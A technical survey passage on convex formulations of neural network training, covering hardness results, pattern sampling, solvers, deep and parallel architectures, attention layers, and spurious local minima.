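Training a narrow network remains NP-hard with weight decay, although Zeger and Pilanci also credit weight decay with overcoming the hardness. If $k$ neurons can fit the data exactly, the optimal value of the penalised problem tends to zero as $\beta$ does. If they can't, the value stays above some positive constant, because the outputs that $k$ neurons can produce form a finite union of closed cones. The optimal value at a small enough $\beta$ therefore distinguishes the two cases, and such a $\beta$ takes only polynomially many digits to write down.

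Other results let the input dimension grow and concern even smaller networks, again without weight decay:

- **One neuron.** Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality*, prove that minimising the training error is NP-hard for a wide range of losses. Deciding whether a perfect fit exists is easy in this case, by linear programming.
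- **Two or more neurons with a linear output.** Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, prove NP-hardness even when some network of the same kind generated the targets.
- **Two neurons that feed a third ReLU.** Boob, Dey and Lan, in *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018), prove that finding an exact fit is NP-hard, but give a polynomial-time algorithm for fixed input dimension.

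Pilanci and Ergen cite Boob, Dey and Lan for the claim that their program's exponential dependence on $d$ cannot be improved unless P = NP. This claim is stronger than the theorem, which covers narrow networks with a ReLU at the output and no penalty. NP-hardness also rules out only polynomial time, so a running time such as $2^{\sqrt d}$ would still be possible. For wide networks with weight decay, the hardness of finding the best neuron to add is better evidence, because that search amounts to checking the constraints of the dual problem.

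### Lower bounds that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Complexity theorists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) to rule out running times between polynomial and exponential. The hypothesis is that, for some constant $c>0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs time $2^{cn}$. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three variables each.

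The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that runs in time $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, up to a polynomial factor, as Lance Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes the hypothesis. Both refutations have computer-checked proofs. Several lower bounds for training are therefore no longer supported. In the table, $n^{o(d)}$ means a power of $n$ whose exponent grows more slowly than $d$, and $\rho$ is any computable function.

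| Lower bound | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron: no algorithm takes time $\rho(d)\,n^{o(d)}$ (Froese and colleagues) | ETH | Unsupported |
| Four neurons, exact fit: no algorithm takes time $\rho(d)\,n^{o(d)}$ (Froese and Hertrich) | ETH | Unsupported |
| Several neurons: time needed for approximate training (Goel and colleagues) | Gap-ETH, which implies ETH | Unsupported |
| One neuron: time exponential in $1/\epsilon^2$ for error $\epsilon$ (Goel and colleagues) | Hardness of finding dense subgraphs | Depends on a separate hypothesis |

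The refutation also affects claims that existing algorithms are optimal. Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for training ReLU networks of constant size, provided each hidden neuron feeds at most one other neuron. The algorithm still works, but their claim that its running time is essentially optimal for a single neuron relies on the ETH-based bound of Froese and colleagues, which it matches. Zeger and Pilanci's statement that exponential dependence on $d$ is unavoidable likewise requires a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

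These lower bounds may still be true, since, as Fortnow notes, the failure of the hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false. The new algorithm also doesn't speed up training. The proof by Froese and colleagues converts a graph problem into a training problem, and a fast algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't provide a conversion in the other direction.

The NP-hardness results don't depend on the hypothesis. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) shows that finding the smallest number of neurons for such networks is NP-hard even with a single input.

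### Using only some of the patterns

Most data sets have too many patterns to list. Pilanci and Ergen suggest drawing random Gaussian weight vectors $g$ and keeping only the patterns they produce. Leaving out a pattern amounts to setting its variables to zero, so the reduced program's value is an upper bound on the optimum, and its solution still converts into a ReLU network. Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci (2022) prove in *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that the reduced program is exact if the sample contains all the patterns used by at least one optimal network.

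The probability of drawing a pattern is the share of all directions that its cone covers. In the three-point example, the pattern with all inputs active has probability $3/8$, and the two patterns that separate $(1,0)$ from the other inputs have probability $1/8$ each. Nearly parallel inputs create thin cones that random draws rarely hit. Zeger and Pilanci mention a result that about $P\log P$ draws, where $P$ is the number of patterns, are enough to find a global optimum with high probability. This is already more draws than there are patterns. It is the number needed to collect all $P$ patterns when they are equally likely, so thin cones would require more.

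In *Convex Geometry and Duality of Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Ergen and Pilanci (2021) avoid listing patterns by working with the dual problem. Their cutting-plane method starts with the constraints for a few neurons and repeatedly adds the most violated one. Finding that constraint again requires the hard search for the best neuron, so they replace the search with a convex relaxation, which is exact for spike-free data.

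### Dropping the cone constraints

Even with few patterns, the constraints $u_i,v_i\in K_i$ make the program slow to solve. Mishkin and colleagues drop them, which leaves an ordinary group lasso with one free vector $u_i$ per pattern. This group lasso describes a network of gated ReLUs, where a fixed vector $g_i$ determines which inputs activate a neuron and the trained vector $u_i$ determines only the neuron's output on those inputs.

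To get back to a ReLU network, we have to write each $u_i$ as a difference $v-w$ of two vectors in $K_i$. In the three-point example, the pattern with only $(2,2)$ and $(3,3)$ active has the cone $a+b\ge0$, $a\le0$. The vector $(1,0)$ is not in this cone, but

$$(1,0)=(0,1)-(-1,1),$$

and both vectors on the right are. The gated network pays a penalty proportional to 1 for this vector, while the ReLU network pays $1+\sqrt2\approx2.41$, the lowest cost of any such split.

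Without weight decay these lengths don't matter, and Mishkin and colleagues prove that the gated and ReLU problems are equivalent for a suitable set of patterns. With weight decay, the gated problem approximates the ReLU problem. If the training inputs are orthogonal, splitting a vector at most doubles its penalty. Mishkin and colleagues state this bound for all linearly independent inputs, but the example contradicts it. Without the redundant point $(3,3)$, the inputs are linearly independent and the cone is the same, so the penalty still grows by a factor of 2.41. In general the cones can be so narrow that no fixed factor bounds the growth, so the guarantee depends on the data.

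### A guarantee for random data

Kim and Pilanci (2024), in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, combine this splitting argument with random sampling of patterns. They assume that all entries of $X$ are independent standard Gaussian variables, that $n/d$ is a constant $c\ge1$, and that $d$ is large enough. They sample $m/2$ patterns for a network of width

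$$m=\kappa\max\{m^*,\;320(\sqrt c+1)^2\log(n/\delta)\},\qquad \kappa\ge1,$$

where $m^*$ is the critical width and $\delta$ controls the probability of failure. With high probability, the optimal value $p^*$ of the training problem and the value $\tilde p$ of the sampled program then satisfy

$$p^*\le\tilde p\le C\sqrt{\log 2n}\;p^*$$

for some constant $C\ge1$. The proof first shows that random patterns are good enough for the gated problem. It then shows that for Gaussian data the cones are wide enough for the splitting to raise the penalty by at most a factor of order $\sqrt{\log 2n}$.

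An interior-point solver needs on the order of $d^3m^3$ operations. This is polynomial in every dimension and exponentially fewer than listing all patterns would take. The constants are still large. With $n=d=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives a required width of about 12,700, although 1,000 neurons are always enough for an exact convex formulation.

The factor $\sqrt{\log 2n}$ is about 2.8 for 1,000 examples. The zero network has the value $\tfrac12\|y\|^2$ without any training, so with 1,000 examples the guarantee is informative only if the optimum is below about 36% of that value. Zeger and Pilanci write that the result enables "fully polynomial-time approximation schemes", but such a scheme must reach any chosen accuracy, which this theorem doesn't guarantee.

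### Faster solvers

Interior-point solvers are accurate but scale badly with the number of variables. For the gated problem, Mishkin and colleagues use an accelerated proximal gradient method. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the squared loss, then shortens every vector $u_i$ by a fixed amount, or sets it to zero if it is shorter than that amount. Momentum from earlier steps speeds up convergence. Getting within $\epsilon$ of the optimum takes on the order of $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ iterations, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ for the simpler subgradient method. At $\epsilon=10^{-4}$, ignoring constants, that is 100 iterations instead of 100 million.

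For the original program with cone constraints, they use an augmented Lagrangian method. This method solves a series of unconstrained problems with a penalty for violating the constraints, adjusting the penalty after each one.

*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) describes CRONOS, a 2024 solver that keeps separate copies of the variables for the squared loss and for the penalty. One update solves a least-squares problem, another shortens the vectors and enforces the inequalities, and a third pushes the copies towards agreement. After $K$ iterations, both the excess objective and the constraint violation are of order $1/K$, even if the least-squares step is approximate.

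### Comparisons with SGD and Adam

Mishkin and colleagues trained networks on a synthetic classification problem that a two-layer network can solve perfectly. Four of ten SGD runs ended at suboptimal stationary points, while every run of the convex solver reached perfect accuracy.

They also compared solvers on about 400 training problems from the UC Irvine repository, a collection of mostly small data sets. They counted how many problems each method solved to a relative training accuracy of $10^{-3}$ within a given time. They trained the non-convex network with SGD and with Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts its step sizes. For each problem, they used the best result from three random initialisations and seven step sizes. Zeger and Pilanci report that the convex formulation gave better training performance and that the proximal solver converged faster than traditional methods. The comparison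 tests how well the methods minimise the training objective, but not how well the networks predict new data.

Two forecasting experiments do measure prediction:

| | Stock exchange | ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predict the log trading volume in New York | Predict the next voltage |
| Inputs | Log volume, Dow Jones return and log volatility at the past 5 steps | The past 3 voltages |
| Data | 4,276 training and 1,770 validation examples | 2,393 observations |
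| Non-convex methods | SGD with momentum and Adam, 5 initialisations | SGD with batches of 100, several learning rates |

On the stock data, the convex program had the lowest validation error overall across weight decay strengths from about $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-1}$, while the results of SGD and Adam varied between initialisations. On the ECG data, the convex program reached a lower training objective than SGD and predicted the test signal better. Zeger and Pilanci attribute the network's advantage over a linear model to its ability to treat spikes and rest phases differently.

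The stock data have 15 inputs and therefore up to about $10^{40}$ patterns, so the convex solver can only have used a selection of them. Its result doesn't depend on initial weights, but if the patterns were sampled at random, it would depend on which ones were drawn. The ECG data have at most 5.7 million patterns, which could conceivably all be listed. Both experiments use two-layer networks with few inputs, so they don't show whether convex training has any advantage on the deep networks and high-dimensional data for which people usually use SGD and Adam.

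### Recovering sparse networks

If each neuron has only a few nonzero inner weights, there are far fewer patterns. With 100 inputs and two nonzero weights per neuron, there are 4,950 ways to choose the two inputs. With 1,000 examples, each choice gives at most 2,000 patterns, so there are at most about 10 million in total.

*A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* uses this setting to prove that an algorithm called iterative hard thresholding recovers, with high probability, the exact weights of a sparse network from its outputs on random Gaussian inputs. With a fixed list of patterns, the outputs are linear in the products of inner and outer weights, so the squared loss is convex in these products, but the requirement that most weights be zero is not convex. The algorithm alternates a gradient step with a step that keeps only the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The proof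 shows that the loss has enough curvature along sparse directions for this to work.

One of its conditions is that any two patterns in the list differ on at least a fixed fraction of the examples. A complete list of patterns for real-valued weights cannot satisfy this when there are many examples, because moving $w$ into a neighbouring cone usually changes the pattern on just one example. The condition is more plausible for a limited set of candidate neurons, such as those with inner weights $-1$, $0$ and $1$, a case the paper considers. In small experiments that sampled the patterns, the method often did better than repeatedly pruning a dense network, and it used less memory.

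### Convex heads for preference learning

Feng and Pilanci apply the convex program to preference learning, which trains a language model on pairs of responses where people or another model preferred one to the other. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the language model's own weights, which is a large non-convex problem. Feng and Pilanci's method, COALA, freezes the language model and trains a small two-layer ReLU network, called a head, on its internal features. Training has two stages:

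1. CRONOS solves the convex program for the head, using a sample of activation patterns.
2. The head's inner weights are then fixed, and logistic regression on the preference pairs adjusts its outer weights.

Both stages are convex only because the language model is frozen. The head produces a preference score for a response but doesn't change the model's probabilities.

COALA used 17.6% as much computation as DPO for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on EduFeedback, a data set of synthetic conversations between students and tutors. It ran on a GPU with 24 GB of memory, while the other methods used one with 40 GB. With GPT-4o as the judge, COALA's win rate against GPT-4's responses, corrected for length, was 40.9%, compared with 40.7% for DPO. On film reviews from IMDb, the rates were 27.6% for COALA and 21.8% for DPO. In a blind survey of 107 people, COALA's responses won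 39.1% of the time on EduFeedback and DPO's won 28.8%.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of convexity, because COALA and DPO train different weights with different objectives. Training the same head on the same frozen features with SGD or Adam would be a more direct test. Feng and Pilanci acknowledge that a frozen model limits what the head can learn, for instance when the features don't capture the stylistic differences people care about.

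They also cite Kim and Pilanci as proving that the difference between the sampled program and the original problem is negligible. But the theorem allows the two to differ by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$, and it assumes independent Gaussian inputs, which a language model's features are not.

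## Deeper networks and other architectures

The two-layer theorem holds because weight decay becomes a sum of norms once each neuron's two layers are balanced. This reduction fails with three or more layers, even with only one weight per layer.

### Three weights instead of two

Let $f(x) = w_1 w_2 \cdots w_L\, x$ and write $\theta$ for the product of the weights. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means,

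$$\sum_{l=1}^L w_l^2 \;\ge\; L\,|\theta|^{2/L},$$

with equality when all the $|w_l|$ are equal. The right-hand side is convex in $\theta$ for $L \le 2$ and not for $L > 2$. Take the earlier example of fitting the target 2 at $x = 1$, with three weights instead of two and the penalty $\tfrac12\sum_l w_l^2$. The problem over $\theta$ is to minimise

$$\tfrac12(2-\theta)^2 + \tfrac32|\theta|^{2/3}.$$

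This function has two global minima, at $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 1$, where its value is 2, and it rises to about 2.13 between them. The minimisers of a convex function form a convex set, so no convex function of $\theta$ has exactly these two minimisers.

Widening the layers or adding ReLUs does not reduce the sum of squared weights needed to produce a given output. Suppose the layers have weight matrices $W_1, \ldots, W_L$ and the only training input is $x = 1$. A ReLU never increases a vector's length, so $|f(1)|$ is at most the product of the Frobenius norms $\|W_l\|_F$. By the AM-GM inequality, a network of any width that outputs $\theta$ must then have $\sum_{l=1}^L \|W_l\|_F^2 \geq L|\theta|^{2/L}$.

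Penalising $L$-th powers helps, because $\sum_l |w_l|^L \ge L|\theta|$, again with equality when the $|w_l|$ are equal. With half the sum of cubes as the penalty, the example becomes $\tfrac12(2-\theta)^2 + \tfrac32|\theta|$, which is convex, with its only minimum at $\theta = 0.5$. This penalty meets Haeffele and Vidal's requirement of equal powers, because scaling every weight by $s > 0$ multiplies both the output and the penalty by $s^L$, whereas it multiplies weight decay by only $s^2$.

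### Duality gaps in deep linear networks

Wang, Ergen and Pilanci (2021), in *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap*, extend the scalar formula to linear networks. If the hidden layers are wide enough to produce the matrix $W$ with singular values $\sigma_i$, then

$$\min_{W_1W_2\cdots W_L = W}\; \tfrac12\sum_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|_F^2 \;=\; \tfrac L2\sum_i \sigma_i^{2/L}.$$

The minimum occurs when every layer has the singular values $\sigma_i^{1/L}$. For $L = 2$ the right-hand side is the nuclear norm. As $L$ grows, each nonzero $\sigma_i^{2/L}$ approaches 1, so the sum approaches the rank. Depth therefore strengthens the preference for low rank. For example, the right-hand side is 2 for both $\operatorname{diag}(2,0)$ and $\operatorname{diag}(1,1)$ with two layers, but with three layers it is 2.38 for the first and 3 for the second.

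Taking the dual directly is useless here, because it replaces the penalty by the largest convex function below it. For $|\theta|^{2/3}$ that function is zero, so in the scalar example the dual's lower bound would be 0, although the optimum is 2. Wang and colleagues therefore limit the norm of each of the first $L-2$ layers to a fixed number $t$ and take the dual of the remaining problem. They require an exact fit $XW = Y$, and write $W^*$ for the smallest matrix that achieves it. The optimal values of this problem and its dual are

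$$P(t) = t^{-(L-2)}\Big(\sum_i\sigma_i(W^*)^{2/L}\Big)^{L/2}, \qquad D(t) = t^{-(L-2)}\sum_i\sigma_i(W^*).$$

For $L \ge 3$ there is usually a gap. Wang and colleagues state that the gap is zero exactly when all singular values are equal, but their own formulas contradict this. The $2\times2$ identity matrix has equal singular values, yet for $L = 3$ and $t = 1$ the formulas give two different values, $2\sqrt2$ and 2. The gap is zero only if $W^*$ has rank at most 1, as it does in every network with a single output. Even then the whole problem is not convex, because minimising over $t$ reintroduces the power $2/L$.

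A problem with a duality gap can still be easy to solve. Among all exact fits, $W^*$ also has the smallest sum $\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/L}$, so splitting each of its singular values into $L$ equal factors, one per layer, gives globally optimal weights without any search.

### Parallel branches and a matching penalty

With matrices, $L$-th powers alone are not enough. The earlier convexity proof placed two networks side by side and added their penalties. Combining two deep networks into one this way makes each layer's two weight matrices blocks of a larger matrix. The squared Frobenius norms of the blocks add up, but the $L$-th powers of the norms don't, because $(a^2+b^2)^{L/2}$ exceeds $a^L + b^L$ for positive block norms $a$ and $b$ when $L > 2$.

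Wang and colleagues therefore use a parallel architecture, a sum of separate deep networks called branches. Each branch has its own weights in every layer and a single neuron in its last hidden layer. The penalty is half the sum of $\|W\|_F^L$ over all layers of all branches, so it adds up over branches and scales with the same power of the weights as the output does. The side-by-side proof then works with branches in place of neurons.

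Three-layer linear networks show that both changes are necessary. A convex penalty cannot be larger at $\operatorname{diag}(1,1)$ than at both $\operatorname{diag}(2,0)$ and $\operatorname{diag}(0,2)$, because $\operatorname{diag}(1,1)$ is their average.

| Architecture | Penalty | Cost of $\operatorname{diag}(2,0)$ or $\operatorname{diag}(0,2)$ | Cost of $\operatorname{diag}(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
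| Single or parallel | Squares | 2.38 | 3 |
| Single | Cubes | 3 | 4.24 |
| Parallel | Cubes | 3 | 3 |

In the last row, the induced regulariser is $\tfrac32$ times the nuclear norm. For parallel networks of any depth, linear or ReLU, Wang and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero if there are enough branches, and $KN+1$ are always enough for $N$ examples and $K$ outputs. They prove this for exact fits and expect it to extend to ordinary losses. However, the dual has a constraint for every possible branch, and they note that finding the branches that attain the bound can be difficult.

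### A three-layer program with path regularisation

For ReLU networks with three layers, activation patterns again lead to a finite program. Ergen and Pilanci (2021), in *Path Regularization*, penalise each branch by

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\|w_i\|^2\, b_{ij}^2\, c_j^2}.$$

Here $w_i$ contains the inner weights of neuron $i$ in the first hidden layer, $b_{ij}$ is the weight connecting neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the second, and $c_j$ is the outer weight of neuron $j$. Each term is the product of the squared weights along one path through the branch. With one weight per layer, the penalty is $|\theta|$.

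The program is easiest to derive when the second hidden layer has one neuron, with weights $b_i$ and $c$. Let $D_i$ be the pattern of neuron $i$ in the first hidden layer, $D'$ the pattern of the second-layer neuron, and $s_i$ the sign of $b_i$. With $z_i = |c\,b_i|\,w_i$, the branch has the training outputs

$$\pm D'\sum_{i=1}^{m_1} s_i D_i X z_i$$

and the penalty $\sqrt{\sum_i\|z_i\|^2}$. The sign in front is that of $c$. The patterns require

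$$(2D_i - I)Xz_i \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } i, \qquad (2D'-I)\sum_i s_iD_iXz_i \ge 0.$$

Once we fix the patterns and signs, both the outputs and the constraints are linear in the $z_i$. Two branches with the same patterns and signs can merge by adding their vectors $z_i$, just as neurons did in two-layer networks. This leaves at most two branches for each combination $k$ of patterns and signs, one with positive $c$ and one with negative $c$. The resulting program is

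$$\min\;\tfrac12\Big\|\sum_k D'_k\sum_{i=1}^{m_1}s_{ki}D_{ki}X(u_{ki}-v_{ki}) - y\Big\|^2 + \beta\sum_k\big(\|U_k\|_F+\|V_k\|_F\big),$$

where $U_k$ and $V_k$ have the columns $u_{ki}$ and $v_{ki}$, and both sets of columns satisfy the constraints for combination $k$. With $m_2$ neurons in the second hidden layer of each branch, only the penalty strength changes, from $\beta$ to $\beta/\sqrt{m_2}$. The reason is that dividing one neuron's output equally among $m_2$ copies divides the path penalty by $\sqrt{m_2}$.

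Ergen and Pilanci's earlier program, in *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (2021), stays closer to weight decay. They apply weight decay only to the last two layers and limit the norm of the first layer to 1, arguing that adjusting $\beta$ makes up for the missing penalty. But with ordinary weight decay, the best norm for the first layer depends on the function, which is why the power $2/3$ appears in the scalar example.

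Depth makes the programs far larger. For data of rank $r$ and $m_2 = 1$, Ergen and Pilanci put the cost of solving the path-regularised program at

$$O\Big(\big[d\,m_1\,(2n^r)^{m_1+1}\big]^3\Big).$$

The bound on the solving time of the two-layer program didn't depend on the number of neurons, but for three layers the exponent of $n$ is $3r(m_1+1)$, which grows with the width $m_1$. With $r = 2$ and $m_1 = 10$, the exponent is 66, compared with 6 for two layers, so doubling the number of examples multiplies the bound by about $7\cdot10^{19}$. For four layers with ten neurons in each of the first two hidden layers, the general formula gives an exponent of 666.

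To reduce the cost, they replace the data by an approximation of lower rank $r$. If $\sigma_{r+1}$ is the largest singular value they discard and the loss changes at most $R$ times as fast as the outputs, this raises the optimal value by at most a factor of

$$\Big(1+\frac{\sqrt{m_1m_2}\,R\,\sigma_{r+1}}{\beta}\Big)^2.$$

Ergen and Pilanci expect this factor to be close to 1 in practice because singular values usually decay quickly. In their test, with $m_1 = m_2 = 1$, $\sigma_{r+1} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor was 121 for $R = 1$, but the actual loss of accuracy was much smaller.

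Ergen and Pilanci also compared the exact program with SGD on five examples with two inputs each. The program reached an objective of 0.0007. With five branches, five runs of SGD ended between 0.0027 and 0.0239, and with 40 branches between 0.0008 and 0.0009. Five branches are enough to represent the optimum for five examples, so the worse results with five branches were failures of SGD. On the image data sets CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the convex model had higher test accuracy than the non-convex one. But it could only have included a tiny share of the possible patterns, and they trained it with SGD and Adam, not with an exact solver.

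### One distribution for each layer

Depth also complicates the formulation over measures. A network's output is linear in the distribution over neurons in its last hidden layer, but each of those neurons applies a non-linear function to an average over the previous layer. *Convex Formulation of Overparameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem with neural feature repopulation, a method that *Over Parameterized Two-level Neural Networks Can Learn Near Optimal Feature Representations* (2019) introduced for two-layer networks.

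The method fixes a reference distribution over neurons for every layer. Suppose some kind of neuron is twice as common in a network as in the reference. We can then use the reference distribution instead and double the outgoing weights of those neurons, without changing any later layer. In general, if the actual density is $p$ and the reference density is $p_0$, the outgoing weights are multiplied by $p/p_0$. After this has been done in every layer, the output is

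$$f(x) = \int \tilde u(z)\, h(z,x)\, p_0(z)\,dz,$$

where $h(z,x)$ is the output of neuron $z$ in the fixed reference network and $\tilde u$ contains the adjusted outer weights. The loss is therefore convex in $\tilde u$ and doesn't involve the densities $p$ at all.

The densities now appear only in the penalty. For the outer weights $u$, the penalty $\int \|u\|^2\,p\,dz$ becomes

$$\int\frac{p_0^2\,\|\tilde u\|^2}{p}\,dz.$$

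This is convex in $\tilde u$ and $p$ together, because $a^2/b$ is a convex function of $(a,b)$ for $b > 0$. For the hidden layers, Fang and colleagues add up the absolute values of each neuron's outgoing weights, square the sum and average over neurons. This also gives terms of the form $a^2/b$, where $a$ is linear in the density of the next layer and $b$ is the density of the current one, so the whole objective is convex.

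Ordinary weight decay on the hidden layers gives terms of the form $a/b$ instead, which are not convex. At $(a,b)=(0,1)$ and $(2,3)$, $a/b$ equals 0 and $\tfrac23$, but at the midpoint $(1,2)$ it equals $\tfrac12$, which is above the average of $\tfrac13$. For this case Fang and colleagues prove the weaker result that, if we hold the function fixed, every local minimum over the densities is global.

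Their preferred penalty also has a statistical motivation. As in Maurey's lemma, drawing neurons at random from each layer's distribution gives a finite network whose mean squared error falls at a rate of one over the width. Under some boundedness conditions, the penalty controls the constant in this rate, so it favours features that a small sample of neurons represents well.

The drawback is a problem with infinitely many variables, in which a neuron can be any function that assigns weights to the neurons of the previous layer. The densities must also be positive wherever the reference density is, which excludes every finite network. Fang and colleagues say they don't state some of the analysis with complete rigour. In experiments with four hidden layers, they confirmed a predicted relation between each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. But this relation is a first-order optimality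 condition, so it is weak evidence that the problem is convex.

### Convolution, polynomials, normalisation and attention

For other architectures, the question is again whether the outputs are linear in some new variable and the penalty has a matching power. Zeger and Pilanci list convex formulations for many of these architectures, including networks with threshold activations, networks with quantised weights, and some generative models.

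The two-layer proof needs the least change for two-layer convolutional networks. If the network adds up each filter's ReLU outputs over all patches of an image, every filter acts as one neuron, and its activation pattern records the patches on which it is active. The proof then carries over with ordinary weight decay. If the network has no ReLUs, we can give each filter $w_j$ a separate outer weight for each patch and collect these weights in a vector $\alpha_j$. The outputs are then linear in the matrix $\sum_j w_j\alpha_j^\top$, and weight decay becomes the nuclear norm of this matrix.

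With the quadratic activation $(w\cdot x)^2$, the outputs are

$$\sum_j\alpha_j(w_j\cdot x)^2 = x^\top Z x, \qquad Z = \sum_j\alpha_jw_jw_j^\top.$$

The network's outputs are linear in $Z$, and no activation patterns are needed. But the penalty has to change, because scaling a neuron's weights by $s$ multiplies its output by $s^3$ and its weight decay penalty by $s^2$. With Bartan and Pilanci's penalty, described earlier, the induced regulariser is the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of $Z$, and finding the best neuron to add is an eigenvector problem.

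Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's inputs to a fixed mean and variance over a batch of examples. Zeger and Pilanci report that in the convex formulation this amounts to whitening the data. To see why, suppose the batch is the whole training set and the data have mean zero, and write $X = U\Sigma V^\top$ for the singular value decomposition. With $q = \Sigma V^\top w$,

$$\frac{Xw}{\|Xw\|} = U\,\frac{q}{\|q\|}.$$

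A normalised neuron therefore behaves like a neuron with a weight vector of length 1 on the data $U$, whose columns are orthonormal. In practice, training normalises over small batches that change at every step, so this equivalence no longer holds exactly.

Attention, the central operation of large language models, requires larger changes. An attention layer replaces the vector of each word or word fragment by a weighted average over the whole text, with weights that depend on the text itself. These weights normally come from the softmax function, which makes them positive and sum to 1. If we drop the softmax and let $X$ contain the vectors of one text, an attention head with matrices $A$ and $B$ computes $XAX^\top XB$. This is linear in the products of entries of $A$ with entries of $B$. With enough heads, penalising $\|A\|_F^2+\|B\|_F^2$ leads to a nuclear norm on the matrix of these products.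 But real attention layers factor $A$ into two trained matrices, the query and key matrices, and weight decay on all the factors then again gives a penalty whose power is too low for convexity.

*Resource-Efficient Gesture Recognition through Convexified Attention* (2026) uses projection instead of softmax to compute attention weights that sum to 1. It proves that training with a nuclear-norm penalty is convex in two cases. In the first, the attention weights don't depend on the trained matrix, so the layer cannot learn what to attend to. In the second, computing the attention weights is equivalent to minimising a function that is convex in those weights and the trained matrix together. An ordinary attention layer generally doesn't meet this second condition, because it computes its weights first and the loss afterwards.

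### Exact convex problems that remain intractable

*Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting*, mentioned earlier for its convex form of narrow linear networks, considers the squared loss without a penalty. If the narrowest layer has width $r$, the network can produce exactly the matrices $UV^\top$ of rank at most $r$. The construction has three steps:

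1. Stack $U$ on top of $V$ and multiply the result by its own transpose. This gives a positive semidefinite matrix $W$ of rank at most $r$ that contains $UV^\top$ as a block.
2. Replace the rank limit by a second matrix $W'$ with trace $r$ and eigenvalues between 0 and 1, and require $\operatorname{tr}(W(I-W'))=0$. This forces the columns of $W$ into a space of dimension at most $r$.
3. Introduce new variables for all products of entries of $W$, $W'$ and $I - W'$. The loss and the constraints are linear in these variables, and the only remaining difficulty is to say which values of them are possible.

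The possible values form a generalised completely positive cone, which consists of sums of terms $z\otimes z$ with every $z$ in a given convex cone. The size of the problem doesn't depend on the depth or the number of examples, but it is still large. With $d$ inputs and outputs in total, the variable is a matrix with $1+3d^2$ rows, or about 1.9 million for images with 784 pixels and ten classes.

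Convexity alone doesn't make such a problem tractable, because a solver also needs an efficient way to tell whether a point is in the feasible set, and nobody knows one for completely positive cones in general. Every optimisation problem has an exact convex form in this weak sense. If we add a variable for the objective, the problem becomes minimising a linear function over some set. Replacing that set by its convex hull doesn't change the optimal value, but the difficulty is then in describing the hull.

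Reduced-rank regression, a classical method based on the singular value decomposition, solves this particular problem directly, without the convex form. The convex form can also fail to return a network. If $X$ and $Y$ are both the $2\times2$ identity matrix and $r = 1$, then $\operatorname{diag}(1,0)$ and $\operatorname{diag}(0,1)$ are both optimal. An equal mixture of the two is also optimal for the convex problem, but it gives $\operatorname{diag}(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, a matrix of rank 2 that the network cannot produce. *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting* therefore describes the value of the convex form as mainly structural, and leaves regularised training to future work.

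Linear programs can approximate the training of ordinary deep networks, including convolutional and residual ones. Zeger and Pilanci describe a method by Bienstock, Muñoz and Pokutta that rounds the data and weights to a limited number of bits. For a fixed architecture, the program's size grows linearly with the number of examples but exponentially with the input dimension, and solving it remains intractable for deep networks.

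### Standard networks without a convex equivalent

The most important missing case is the ordinary ReLU network with three or more layers and weight decay. The scalar example rules out a convex problem over its outputs, and no explicit finite convex program in other variables is known. Splitting the network into parallel branches doesn't help as long as the penalty is ordinary weight decay. If the penalty changes but the network remains a single branch, it is not known in general whether the duality gap is zero. For three layers, Wang and colleagues' proof that the gap is zero covers only single-output networks whose training inputs are all multiples of one vector. With path regularisation, Ergen and Pilanci derive an explicit convex program for three layers and leave deeper networks to future work.

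Residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, are also not covered. Ergen and Pilanci present them as a special case of parallel networks, but their construction makes the branches share some weight matrices and fixes others to the identity. The convex program treats all branches as independent, so its solution may not correspond to any residual network. A standard deep network is a parallel network with only one branch, but the theorem usually requires more. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, combine several of these obstacles: softmax attention with trained queries and keys, skip connections, many layers in sequence, and weight decay on all of them.

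## Local minima and the shape of the solution set in weight space

Even when training has an exact convex formulation, people usually run gradient descent on the weights. As a function of the weights, the objective can have spurious local minima, which the convex program lacks.

### Bad minima at every width

In the example with inputs $-1$ and $1$, targets $1$ and $2$, and $\beta=0.5$, the optimum is 1.25, and reaching it takes a neuron active at each input. Suppose instead that every neuron has a negative inner weight, so that it is active only at $-1$. The output at $1$ is then zero, which costs $\tfrac12\cdot2^2=2$, and no small change to the weights alters it. Fitting the other point as well as possible costs another 0.375. All weights with

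$$w_j<0, \qquad \alpha_j=|w_j|, \qquad \sum_j w_j^2=0.5$$

therefore have the objective value 2.375, and no nearby weights do better. These are spurious local minima, and they exist at every width.

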